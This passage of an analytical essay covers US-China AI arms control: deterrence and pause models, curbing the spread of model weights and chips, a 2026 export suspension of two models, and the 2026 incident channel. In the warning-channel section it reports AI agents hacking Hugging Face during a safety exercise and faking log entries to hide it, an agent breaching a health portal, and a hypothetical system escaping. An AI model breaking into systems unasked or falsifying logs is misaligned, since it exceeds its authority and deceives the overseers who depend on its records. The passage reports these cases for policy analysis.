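| Gan | Its rival holds back too, or monitoring may expose it | A pause is worth more, but the threat to end it may become unbelievable |

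Tan disagrees with Roussel's group mainly about whether one state's caution makes the world safer. Caution helps if the careful state has a real chance of finishing first or if the rival would also slow down, but not if the rival will build the same dangerous system a week later. Tan also starts with the race already under way, and contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race and can settle on restraint. This suggests that an agreement is easier to reach early, when both governments can still believe that the other might wait.

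In Gan's model, the punishment for cheating is a return to the race. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower can cheat without fear of punishment. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement stops being worthwhile after 10.4 months. When the risk in a race is only 28 percent, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that neither side will pay for monitoring for long. Sabotage would avoid part of this difficulty, because a government could stop a cheater without joining the race, but it would risk escalation.

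The models also give different results for equally capable states. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause is easiest to sustain between such states, since neither is resigned to losing. In Gan's model, they have the least time to respond to a breach. The United States and China appear to be only months apart in capability, so under the first model they are well placed to agree on a pause, but under the second they would have trouble keeping it.

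### How long an agreement could last

Gan credits *Against racing to AGI* with observing that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. That paper still considers carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing, alongside cooperation. Powell adds that deterrence can also end for economic reasons, because a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Under MAIM, both powers would have to keep renewing their spy networks and means of sabotage for as long as the balance lasted.

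An agreement could slow this decline by limiting the growth of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would no longer fall during the pause. MIRI's draft treaty allows for a cap on yearly chip production. But such a cap is a deep commitment in the sense of Downs and his co-authors, because chips have many valuable uses besides building superintelligence. Both sides would therefore have a stronger reason to cheat from the beginning, even though the cap would remove one reason to cheat late in the pause.

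Another option is a pause short enough to need hardly any monitoring while it runs. If it lasts eight months and the follower needs 12 to catch up, the leader will still be ahead when it restarts, even if it never notices a breach. But the leader can't safely renew the pause without checking, since a follower that had cheated throughout the first term would overtake it four months into the second. If both sides have complied, they can start again, but by month 18 the catch-up time is down to about seven months, so an eight-month term is too long.

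## What rules against the spread of powerful models would add

The models of Tan, Gan, and Roussel and colleagues each involve only two states, but a balance between the United States and China would also depend on how many others could build or obtain the same AI. Two rivals have only one relationship to keep stable, while eight have 28. Each pair would need its own understanding about red lines and its own way to monitor each other. Non-proliferation rules, which keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or to private groups, would limit the number of these relationships.

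Such rules also deal with groups that threats of sabotage can't deter. MAIM works on governments that have data centres to lose. A terrorist group running a copied model on a handful of chips has little to disable, and it may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair deterrence, which restrains what rival powers intend, with non-proliferation, which limits what terrorists and small pariah states can do. They think MAIM itself requires non-proliferation, because agreeing on an escalation ladder is of little use once an extremist faction holds a large stock of AI chips.

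The great powers compete for dominance, but they share an interest in limiting the spread of powerful models. The United States has cooperated with both Russia and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to protect itself. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it helped Russia secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that if the United States guards its AI chips as carefully as fissile material, it can encourage China to do the same.

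### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three levers, which it calls compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Sales to buyers with good records could go ahead without a licence if those buyers reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that declared chips were still there. Owners would also have to prove they had scrapped old chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them. Low-level software on the chips could shut a chip down unless it regularly received a new authorisation, or block connections to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but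 not end it.

Information security protects model weights and research ideas. The recommended measures are fairly ordinary, such as limiting who can reach the weights, vetting staff and having governments share what they know about hackers' methods. They would stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign intelligence services. Closing every route to a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Rivals might also see the isolation of a project as preparation for a bid for dominance.

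AI security covers safeguards against misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter both inputs and outputs. In some tests, it took people tens of thousands of attempts to get past such defences. Developers can also check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need gets help that an anonymous account doesn't. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to test the safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons is secret. They prefer legal liability to licensing, since best practice changes faster than most agencies could rewrite their rules.

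Two of the three levers, chip tracking and safeguards, lose most of their effect if a model's weights are stolen or leaked. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running one takes very few. DeepSeek-R1's weights are 671 billion numbers. Stored at one byte each, they fit in the memory of nine H100s, well under the 16 at which even MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring. Tracking chips may therefore prevent a terrorist group from training its own model, but it can't be relied on to stop the group from running a leaked one. Safeguards can't either, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters and train away its refusals.

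### Denying terrorists and denying each other

Keeping AI from terrorists and keeping it from a rival power are different policies, even when they use the same tools. Each power gains if the other keeps AI from terrorists, but a power that tries to keep AI from its rival is competing with it, and the rival will try to defeat the rules.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sometimes conflates keeping chips from terrorists with keeping them from China. It calls for China's help in guarding chips, but its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally sends them to China. Beijing has good reason to help stop a terrorist group from buying chips, but none to help Washington find chips that Chinese companies bought in spite of American rules. China would probably not cooperate much with a shared register that could serve both purposes. It might work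 better for each power to track its own chips and tell the other only when some went missing.

Hendrycks and colleagues include the theft of model weights among the acts of covert sabotage in their example of an escalation ladder. A minimal regime would thus tolerate, or at least expect, theft between the powers while trying to prevent theft by anyone else. But each theft creates another copy to guard, and the thief may guard it less carefully than the victim did. This is probably less dangerous than a public release of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than governments to use such a model to make a biological weapon.

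One way to sort proposed rules is by whether each power would be glad to see the other enforce them. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that can design pathogens meets this standard, but an embargo on chips for China does not, whatever its other merits.

### The nuclear precedent and its limits

Non-proliferation has a better record than most kinds of arms control. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare ways of governing powerful military technologies and find only one multilateral form with a strong precedent. They call it NPT+, after the nuclear treaty. It has three components:

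- rules that confine the technology to a few states
- agreements or norms about how those states use it
- economic compensation for the states that go without

Great powers like nonproliferation regimes because they preserve the great powers' lead. Compliance is easier to check, since tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a state does at home. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first did. Some regimes don't need a treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their exports of weapons and related technology, is informal and generally regarded as successful.

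By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case, because nuclear weapons were a better substitute and the convention had no means of verification. The ABM Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States left once they seemed more promising. This pattern counts against MIRI's comprehensive treaty. But it is weaker evidence than a list of failed attempts would be, because it is easy to decide after the fact that a weapon states agreed to limit was never very useful.

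Non-proliferation regimes also weaken over time. States outside the group resent the restrictions, and companies inside it want to sell to them. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict Western controls on exports to the communist bloc. Major powers are tempted to make exceptions for friendly states, and some programmes escape notice, as South Africa's nuclear weapons programme did.

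Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that AI fits the model as well as nuclear weapons do. A country can use nuclear power without owning a bomb, but if the chips needed for dangerous AI are also essential to ordinary business, few countries will give them up. They also ask whether the temptation to take risks will level off. Once the superpowers had secure second-strike forces, another warhead added little, which made it easier for them to accept the START limits. If each improvement in AI brings a further advantage, a small group of countries may race as recklessly as a large one. Partial denial can even make matters worse, because a threatened state with too little compute may cut back on safety to keep up. They conclude that it is too soon to say which kind of regime suits AI.

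Combined with deterrence, NPT+ would only have to limit the number of states with powerful models, because MAIM is supposed to restrain the states that have them. But if threats of sabotage don't deter those states, NPT+ would protect the position of the states most likely to build a superintelligence.

### Collusion between superpowers

The bargain in the NPT is only part of why most countries have no nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two common explanations of the treaty: that it is a grand bargain that benefits everybody, and that it is a cartel through which the superpowers protect their privileges. In the paper's game-theoretic model, neither explanation is enough alone. Some states will comply only if the superpowers jointly coerce them, but the superpowers can coerce only a few, so most must comply because the bargain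 suits them.

Both superpowers learned early that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances. Working together let them share the burden of enforcement and kept either from taking advantage of the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman find support for this theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

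Reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, differ on the causes. Hal Brands stresses that states hold back more readily when they expect the great powers to stop their neighbours too. Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman rely too much on French policy towards NATO and the split between China and the Soviet Union. He gives more weight to Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the parity that pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe.

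The theory suggests that enemies could cooperate on AI non-proliferation, but only after both have suffered from proliferation. Washington and Beijing may not feel they have yet. Their own companies are the organisations most able to spread advanced AI, and a free model used worldwide brings its country customers and influence. Petrovics (2026) also argues that nuclear collusion itself has broken down in recent years as China has become a third major nuclear power, even though it remains in the interest of all three.

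### A cartel for a different purpose

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would mainly try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, so that rivals could see each other's military build-up and perhaps later limit parts of it. AI currently makes military and civilian technology harder to tell apart. For example, a crewless cargo ship could carry missiles and still look like any other cargo ship.

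Members might put cryptographic marks in their military systems, run them on separate networks and special hardware, and require them to explain their decisions in terms people understand. Members would impose stricter rules on everyone else than on themselves. A country that wanted military AI or security guarantees from a member would have to adopt the same standards. Companies might join to reach government customers or to avoid being shut out of markets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on nuclear exports, was also created partly to keep commercial competition fair.

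Vaynman and Volpe think two powers would be too few, because other countries and private companies also have significant AI capabilities. They also doubt that one country could impose the rules alone, because they think AI development is too widespread and lacks the choke points of some older technologies. Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree about the choke points. They consider the supply chain for advanced chips, with a single Dutch maker of essential machines, an unusually good one.

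The cartel would help honest states reassure each other, but it would be less effective against states that cheat. A mark identifies a system as military only if the owner includes it, and a government hiding a weapon would leave it out. The cartel would also do little about terrorists, because they would be misusing civilian models. It could supplement a non-proliferation treaty but not replace one.

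### What a treaty might contain

A treaty based on the great powers' shared interest in stopping terrorists could be fairly short. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest its central rule, a ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. The table adds parts of NPT+ and the other proposals to this rule.

| Part of the treaty | Possible terms | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models that, without their safeguards, could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure | Tests can miss abilities, and the testers need secret knowledge |
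| Duties of holders | Guard weights against terrorists and insiders, check customers' identities, and report thefts to the other parties | Companies hold most of the weights, so each government has to bind its own |
| Open weights | No release of a covered model, and independent tests before the release of anything close to one | Nobody can reverse a mistaken release |
| Chips | Each party tracks its own large stocks and reports losses | A group that only wants to run a model needs very few |
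| States without such models | Remote access for peaceful uses, and help with defences such as disease surveillance | A holder can cut off access |

The rules would have to define covered models by their tested abilities. Testers could use a compute limit to decide which models to test first, but it would become less reliable as training methods improved. They would also have to remove a model's safeguards before judging it, because anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same.

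This would be a narrow treaty on the four-step scale. It would not limit how capable a closed model could become, so each power could accept it without slowing its own research. For the same reason, it would do nothing to prevent either power from losing control of its AI.

### Released weights and a lag of a few months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

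If a closed model first crossed the treaty's line in January, these figures suggest that an open-weight model would match it between May and August. If governments needed three months to test the closed model and three more to agree on a response, they would finish in July. An open-weight model released in May would already have been online for two months. Websites could take the files down, but they could not delete copies on private computers. Governments therefore have to agree on the rule before any model crosses the line, based on forecasts that some of them will not believe.

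The capability limit for releases also has to be below the level considered dangerous, since people can improve a model after downloading it. If further training adds the equivalent of three months of progress, developers would have to stop releasing models that are within three months of that level. If open-weight models are four months behind the leading closed model, they would reach the release limit only a month after the closed model became dangerous.

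A standing rule would still be imperfect, because one release is enough to defeat it. If eight developers could each train a covered model, and each had a 5 percent chance a year of releasing one by choice, mistake or theft, the chance of at least one release within a year would be about 34 percent. At a constant rate, the first release would come after about two and a half years on average, and sooner if more developers became able to train such models.

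So the rule would mainly give defenders time, and how much that matters depends on the danger. Software companies can use a powerful closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their products before attackers get an equivalent. Four to seven months may be enough for the most important programs, though hospitals and power companies often install the fixes late. Defences against a new pathogen usually take longer, because they require vaccines, protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Two extra years would help a great deal with these, which is a good reason to start with biology, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

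### Other ways a capability can spread

Developers can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Customer checks and limits on use can slow distillation, but the questions may look like those of ordinary customers.

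Distillation undermines competition between powers more than it undermines the effort against terrorists. If a closed model reliably refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, a developer training a copy on its answers learns nothing from it on that subject. But the developer still gets a better general model, and may publish it. Theft is worse for the effort against terrorists, because the thief gets everything the model can do once its safeguards are removed.

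American chip policy shows how hard it is to pursue denial consistently. The Commerce Department has often sent exporters private letters requiring licences for particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Yet in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind a broader Biden administration rule on the worldwide spread of AI, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. Vaynman and Volpe had already judged that the restrictions were not preventing China from approaching parity.

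These changes make sense if chips are a bargaining tool in a trade rivalry, but much less sense if the aim is to guard them as carefully as fissile material, because each sale puts more chips beyond American control. Other countries asked to join a tracking scheme could reasonably wonder which of these two policies they would be supporting.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to models themselves. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published by Anthropic (2026), describes an order that reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order required the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*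 (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) reports that it did so late that day.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and considered the weakness minor and common to other models. Just Security says the order most likely relied on the department's power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, but calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

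The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026) and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The episode is good evidence that a government can stop access to a closed model within hours, which it can't do with downloaded weights. But the control was crude, because it treated a foreign hospital and a foreign attacker alike, and a rule against terrorists would have to distinguish between them. Companies also do not normally need to know their users' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to check it.

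It also damaged the bargain a treaty would have to offer. Under NPT+, states that forgo powerful models would get remote access to their benefits. After June 2026, any government considering such an offer knows that Washington can withdraw access overnight without explanation. Model holders could promise to give notice and publish their reasons for any withdrawal, or let a neutral body run copies in several countries, although each additional copy would need guarding. Without such a guarantee, a country has a strong reason to prefer a model it can keep on its own computers.

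### Open models and fairness

Avoiding dependence on a foreign supplier is only one argument for open weights. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model closely and test its developer's claims about it. A small company or a university can adapt the model to a local language without sending private data abroad. Open models also put competitive pressure on the few companies that could otherwise charge what they liked, and make it harder for any company or government to control what everyone else may ask a model.

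A ban on open weights could also make rivals more afraid of the leader. If every state can have a model only four months behind the best one, it is harder for any state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a ban would remove some of this levelling effect. The effect is limited, however, because the leader may also have many more chips to run its models on, and it would disappear if fully automated research turned a four-month lag into an enormous gap in capability.

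Nearly all of these benefits would survive a ban on publishing only those models that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, provided that tests could identify them. A developer might also leave dangerous biology out of a model's training and then release the model, although a skilled user might be able to put the missing knowledge back. Defenders of open models have a stronger case against broad limits, such as a ban on releasing any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Such a ban would block many harmless models, and the companies already in the lead would benefit most.

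Broader rules also make the fairness objection more serious. Many countries already think that the five recognised nuclear states have neglected their promise to disarm. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect NPT+ to divide the world again, and think this is probably unavoidable if only some nations hold the most powerful AI. Countries without it could lose more than countries without nuclear weapons do, because AI may come to matter in almost every industry. Remote access would reduce that loss, but the countries holding the models would still decide what the models may do, and could learn a great deal from other countries' questions.

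A ban on releasing only the most dangerous models would restrict these countries much less. They could still download models that write software or read X-rays, and train their own. The ban would also apply to American and Chinese developers. Because it would do little to help one government hold back its rival, the rival may find it easier to accept.

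## Would the great powers sign even a few treaties?

A ban that covers only the release of the most dangerous models might be fairly easy to sign, but so far the United States and China have agreed to much less. In 2026 they promised to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither accepted any limit on what it may build.

### The agreements of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic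 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. More than two years passed without another official round. Xiao (2026) finds this remarkable given how fast AI was developing, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and announced the terms after Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its few sentences on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announce a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems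 that vastly exceed human abilities.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) has the same substance but uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead of Trump's "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, whereas the Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The gaps in the agreement matter more than its name. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super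 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about how much their interests differed.

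Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Korea Times had assumed this meeting was the promised November exchange, and it is unclear whether officials also held a separate exchange. Both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese readout quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

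Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his statement that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xi spoke more broadly in remarks reported by Chinese state media, calling on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The military pledge therefore seems to rest on Bessent's account, and he did not explain what makes an action major.

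| Date and place | What the leaders agreed | Step on the scale | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Lima | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Declared pledge | One military use of AI |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | Declared pledge | Nothing |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account | Declared pledge | Some military uses of AI |

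None of these agreements limits AI capabilities, so both countries could keep every promise in the table and still race to build superintelligence. If they adopted binding written rules for the incident channel, those rules would be a narrow treaty like the 1963 hotline agreement.

### How a warning could prevent a mistaken reprisal

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes break into systems that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and faked log entries to try to cover their tracks. Australia has since reported that one of OpenAI's agents got into an official portal for health data. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American power network without being told to, Washington might believe Beijing had ordered it.

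Mistaking an accident for sabotage would be especially dangerous under MAIM, where covert sabotage and cyberattacks are expected steps on the escalation ladder. A government that made this mistake might respond with the next step. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that states that already distrust each other could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

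An example with invented numbers shows what a warning could do. Suppose Washington has traced an intrusion to a Chinese system and thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. Suppose also that Beijing would warn Washington of an accident in 80 percent of real accidents, and would falsely give the same warning in 20 percent of attacks. A warning would then lower Washington's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 percent, and the absence of one would raise it to 80 percent.

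The channel works much less well if companies hide accidents from their own governments. If Beijing learned of so few accidents that it could report only 30 percent of them, a warning would lower the chance that an incident was an attack only to 40 percent, and silence would leave it at about 53 percent. The greater danger is that Washington might still expect Beijing to report 80 percent, and so treat silence as strong evidence of an attack when it was almost no evidence.

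Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold would catch more incidents that could be misunderstood, but it would require companies to disclose far more.

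A government may also hesitate to send a truthful warning because doing so would reveal what its AI can do. If a system escaped while doing fully automated research, the rival would learn from the warning that the state had crossed MAIM's main red line, so the state might prefer to stay silent and hope nobody traced the intrusion. The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents involving ordinary commercial systems and worst for accidents in the projects that rivals fear most.

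### What each government rules out

The Trump administration has set limits on where the dialogue may lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump told APEC leaders in November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

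China's public statements are more favorable to international rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A ministry spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* wants the United Nations to have a central role. But Wang also spoke of developing AI together, and neither he nor the spokesman offered to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A pause would preserve the American lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the weaker side is also harder to bring into a pause.

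Beijing also opposes American export controls on chips. When Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This opposition makes it harder to win Chinese support for any agreement based on tracking chips. A comprehensive treaty would have to overcome both this resistance and the American objection to an international authority.

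Some American critics reject even modest arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while American courts made the United States comply. They also think verification is almost impossible, and would rather keep chips and chipmaking tools from China. They cite estimates that control of these choke points has a half-life of five to ten years, and concede that current enforcement has gaps.

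Their objection is a serious one against capability limits, because most tools for checking them are not ready. It is weak against an incident channel, because the United States would not have to slow its own research even if China sent false warnings or none. The channel might suit an administration that wants to stay ahead, since Bessent said in May that he doubted there would be any talks with China if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. His remark also suggests that American interest in talking could fade if the lead disappeared.

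Chinese experts have made proposals that fit between these positions. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, has proposed a "minimum framework" without fixed red lines. Leaving them out would make the framework easier to sign, because neither side would have to define fully automated research or reveal how much it would tolerate. The lack of fixed red lines would also be a weakness for MAIM, since each government would still have to guess what might provoke sabotage.

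Tsinghua CISS, by contrast, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic but mutually acceptable red lines crucial. These positions are compatible if the red lines apply only to particular uses. Two governments can more easily agree that no AI may launch a missile than on when AI research has become too automated. Another Chinese expert, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests starting with shared terms, joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety tests.

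### Russia and countries without leading models

The dialogue includes only the United States and China, and an agreement between them would not stop Russia from sabotaging either country's AI projects. Russia has few leading AI projects that others could disable in return, so to deter it, the United States or China would have to threaten something else, such as its military or economy.

Russia would also get little from a pledge against sabotage. It would give up one of its few ways to influence the AI race in exchange for protecting its own AI projects, which nobody has much reason to attack. President Putin might therefore ask for something unrelated to AI, such as the limits on American missile defences he has already sought. Trump called in September for arms control talks with both Russia and China (Tulsa Today, *Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026), but China refuses for now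 to join nuclear talks.

If someone sabotaged an American project, a channel to Beijing could help Washington work out who did it. A bare denial would prove little, since a guilty government would also deny it. Beijing could be more persuasive if it shared technical evidence, but doing so might expose its intelligence methods.

Countries without leading models have different concerns. America's November chip rules require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, because Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad. Such a data centre could also become a target under MAIM, even though its host country has no say in the red lines. An American company's agent breached Australia's health portal, but Australia has no place in the US-China channel. China's call for a larger UN role may appeal to these countries, but the UN could not make either power share its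 warnings.

### Whether thin agreements lead to deeper ones

Thin agreements can lead to deeper ones by making governments less afraid of each other. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), they reduce risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

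Limited agreements can also take the place of deeper ones. A president who has opened a dialogue can claim to be managing the danger without asking his generals or companies to give anything up. Kratsios has more or less promised that the dialogue will not grow into a system of control. McGuire sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, but thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

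The record since 2024 gives each view some support. The Lima statement did not keep the Geneva talks going. But if Bessent's account is right, the leaders extended its principle two years later from nuclear weapons to all major military actions. That is progress, although both commitments are declarations, not treaties, and neither restricts AI development.

A thin agreement is more likely to lead to a deeper one if it creates something the deeper one would need. A working incident channel would require reporting rules, technical staff and a shared definition of an incident, all of which would also help with verification. If the two countries learned to test models in the same way, they could later agree on which ones were too dangerous to release. A declaration about human control creates nothing comparable, because neither side has to build anything or show that it has complied.

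This kind of progress may not require much trust. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, told Brookings (2026) that the talks take place in a context of "mutual interest", not mutual trust. But according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the earlier official dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while Washington treated it more as risk management. If Beijing still sees official talks that way, it may suspend them when relations deteriorate, which is when an incident channel would be most useful.

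Even a successful channel might not lead to limits on AI soon enough. The superpowers took nine years to get from the hotline to SALT I, and Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on what an AI incident is.
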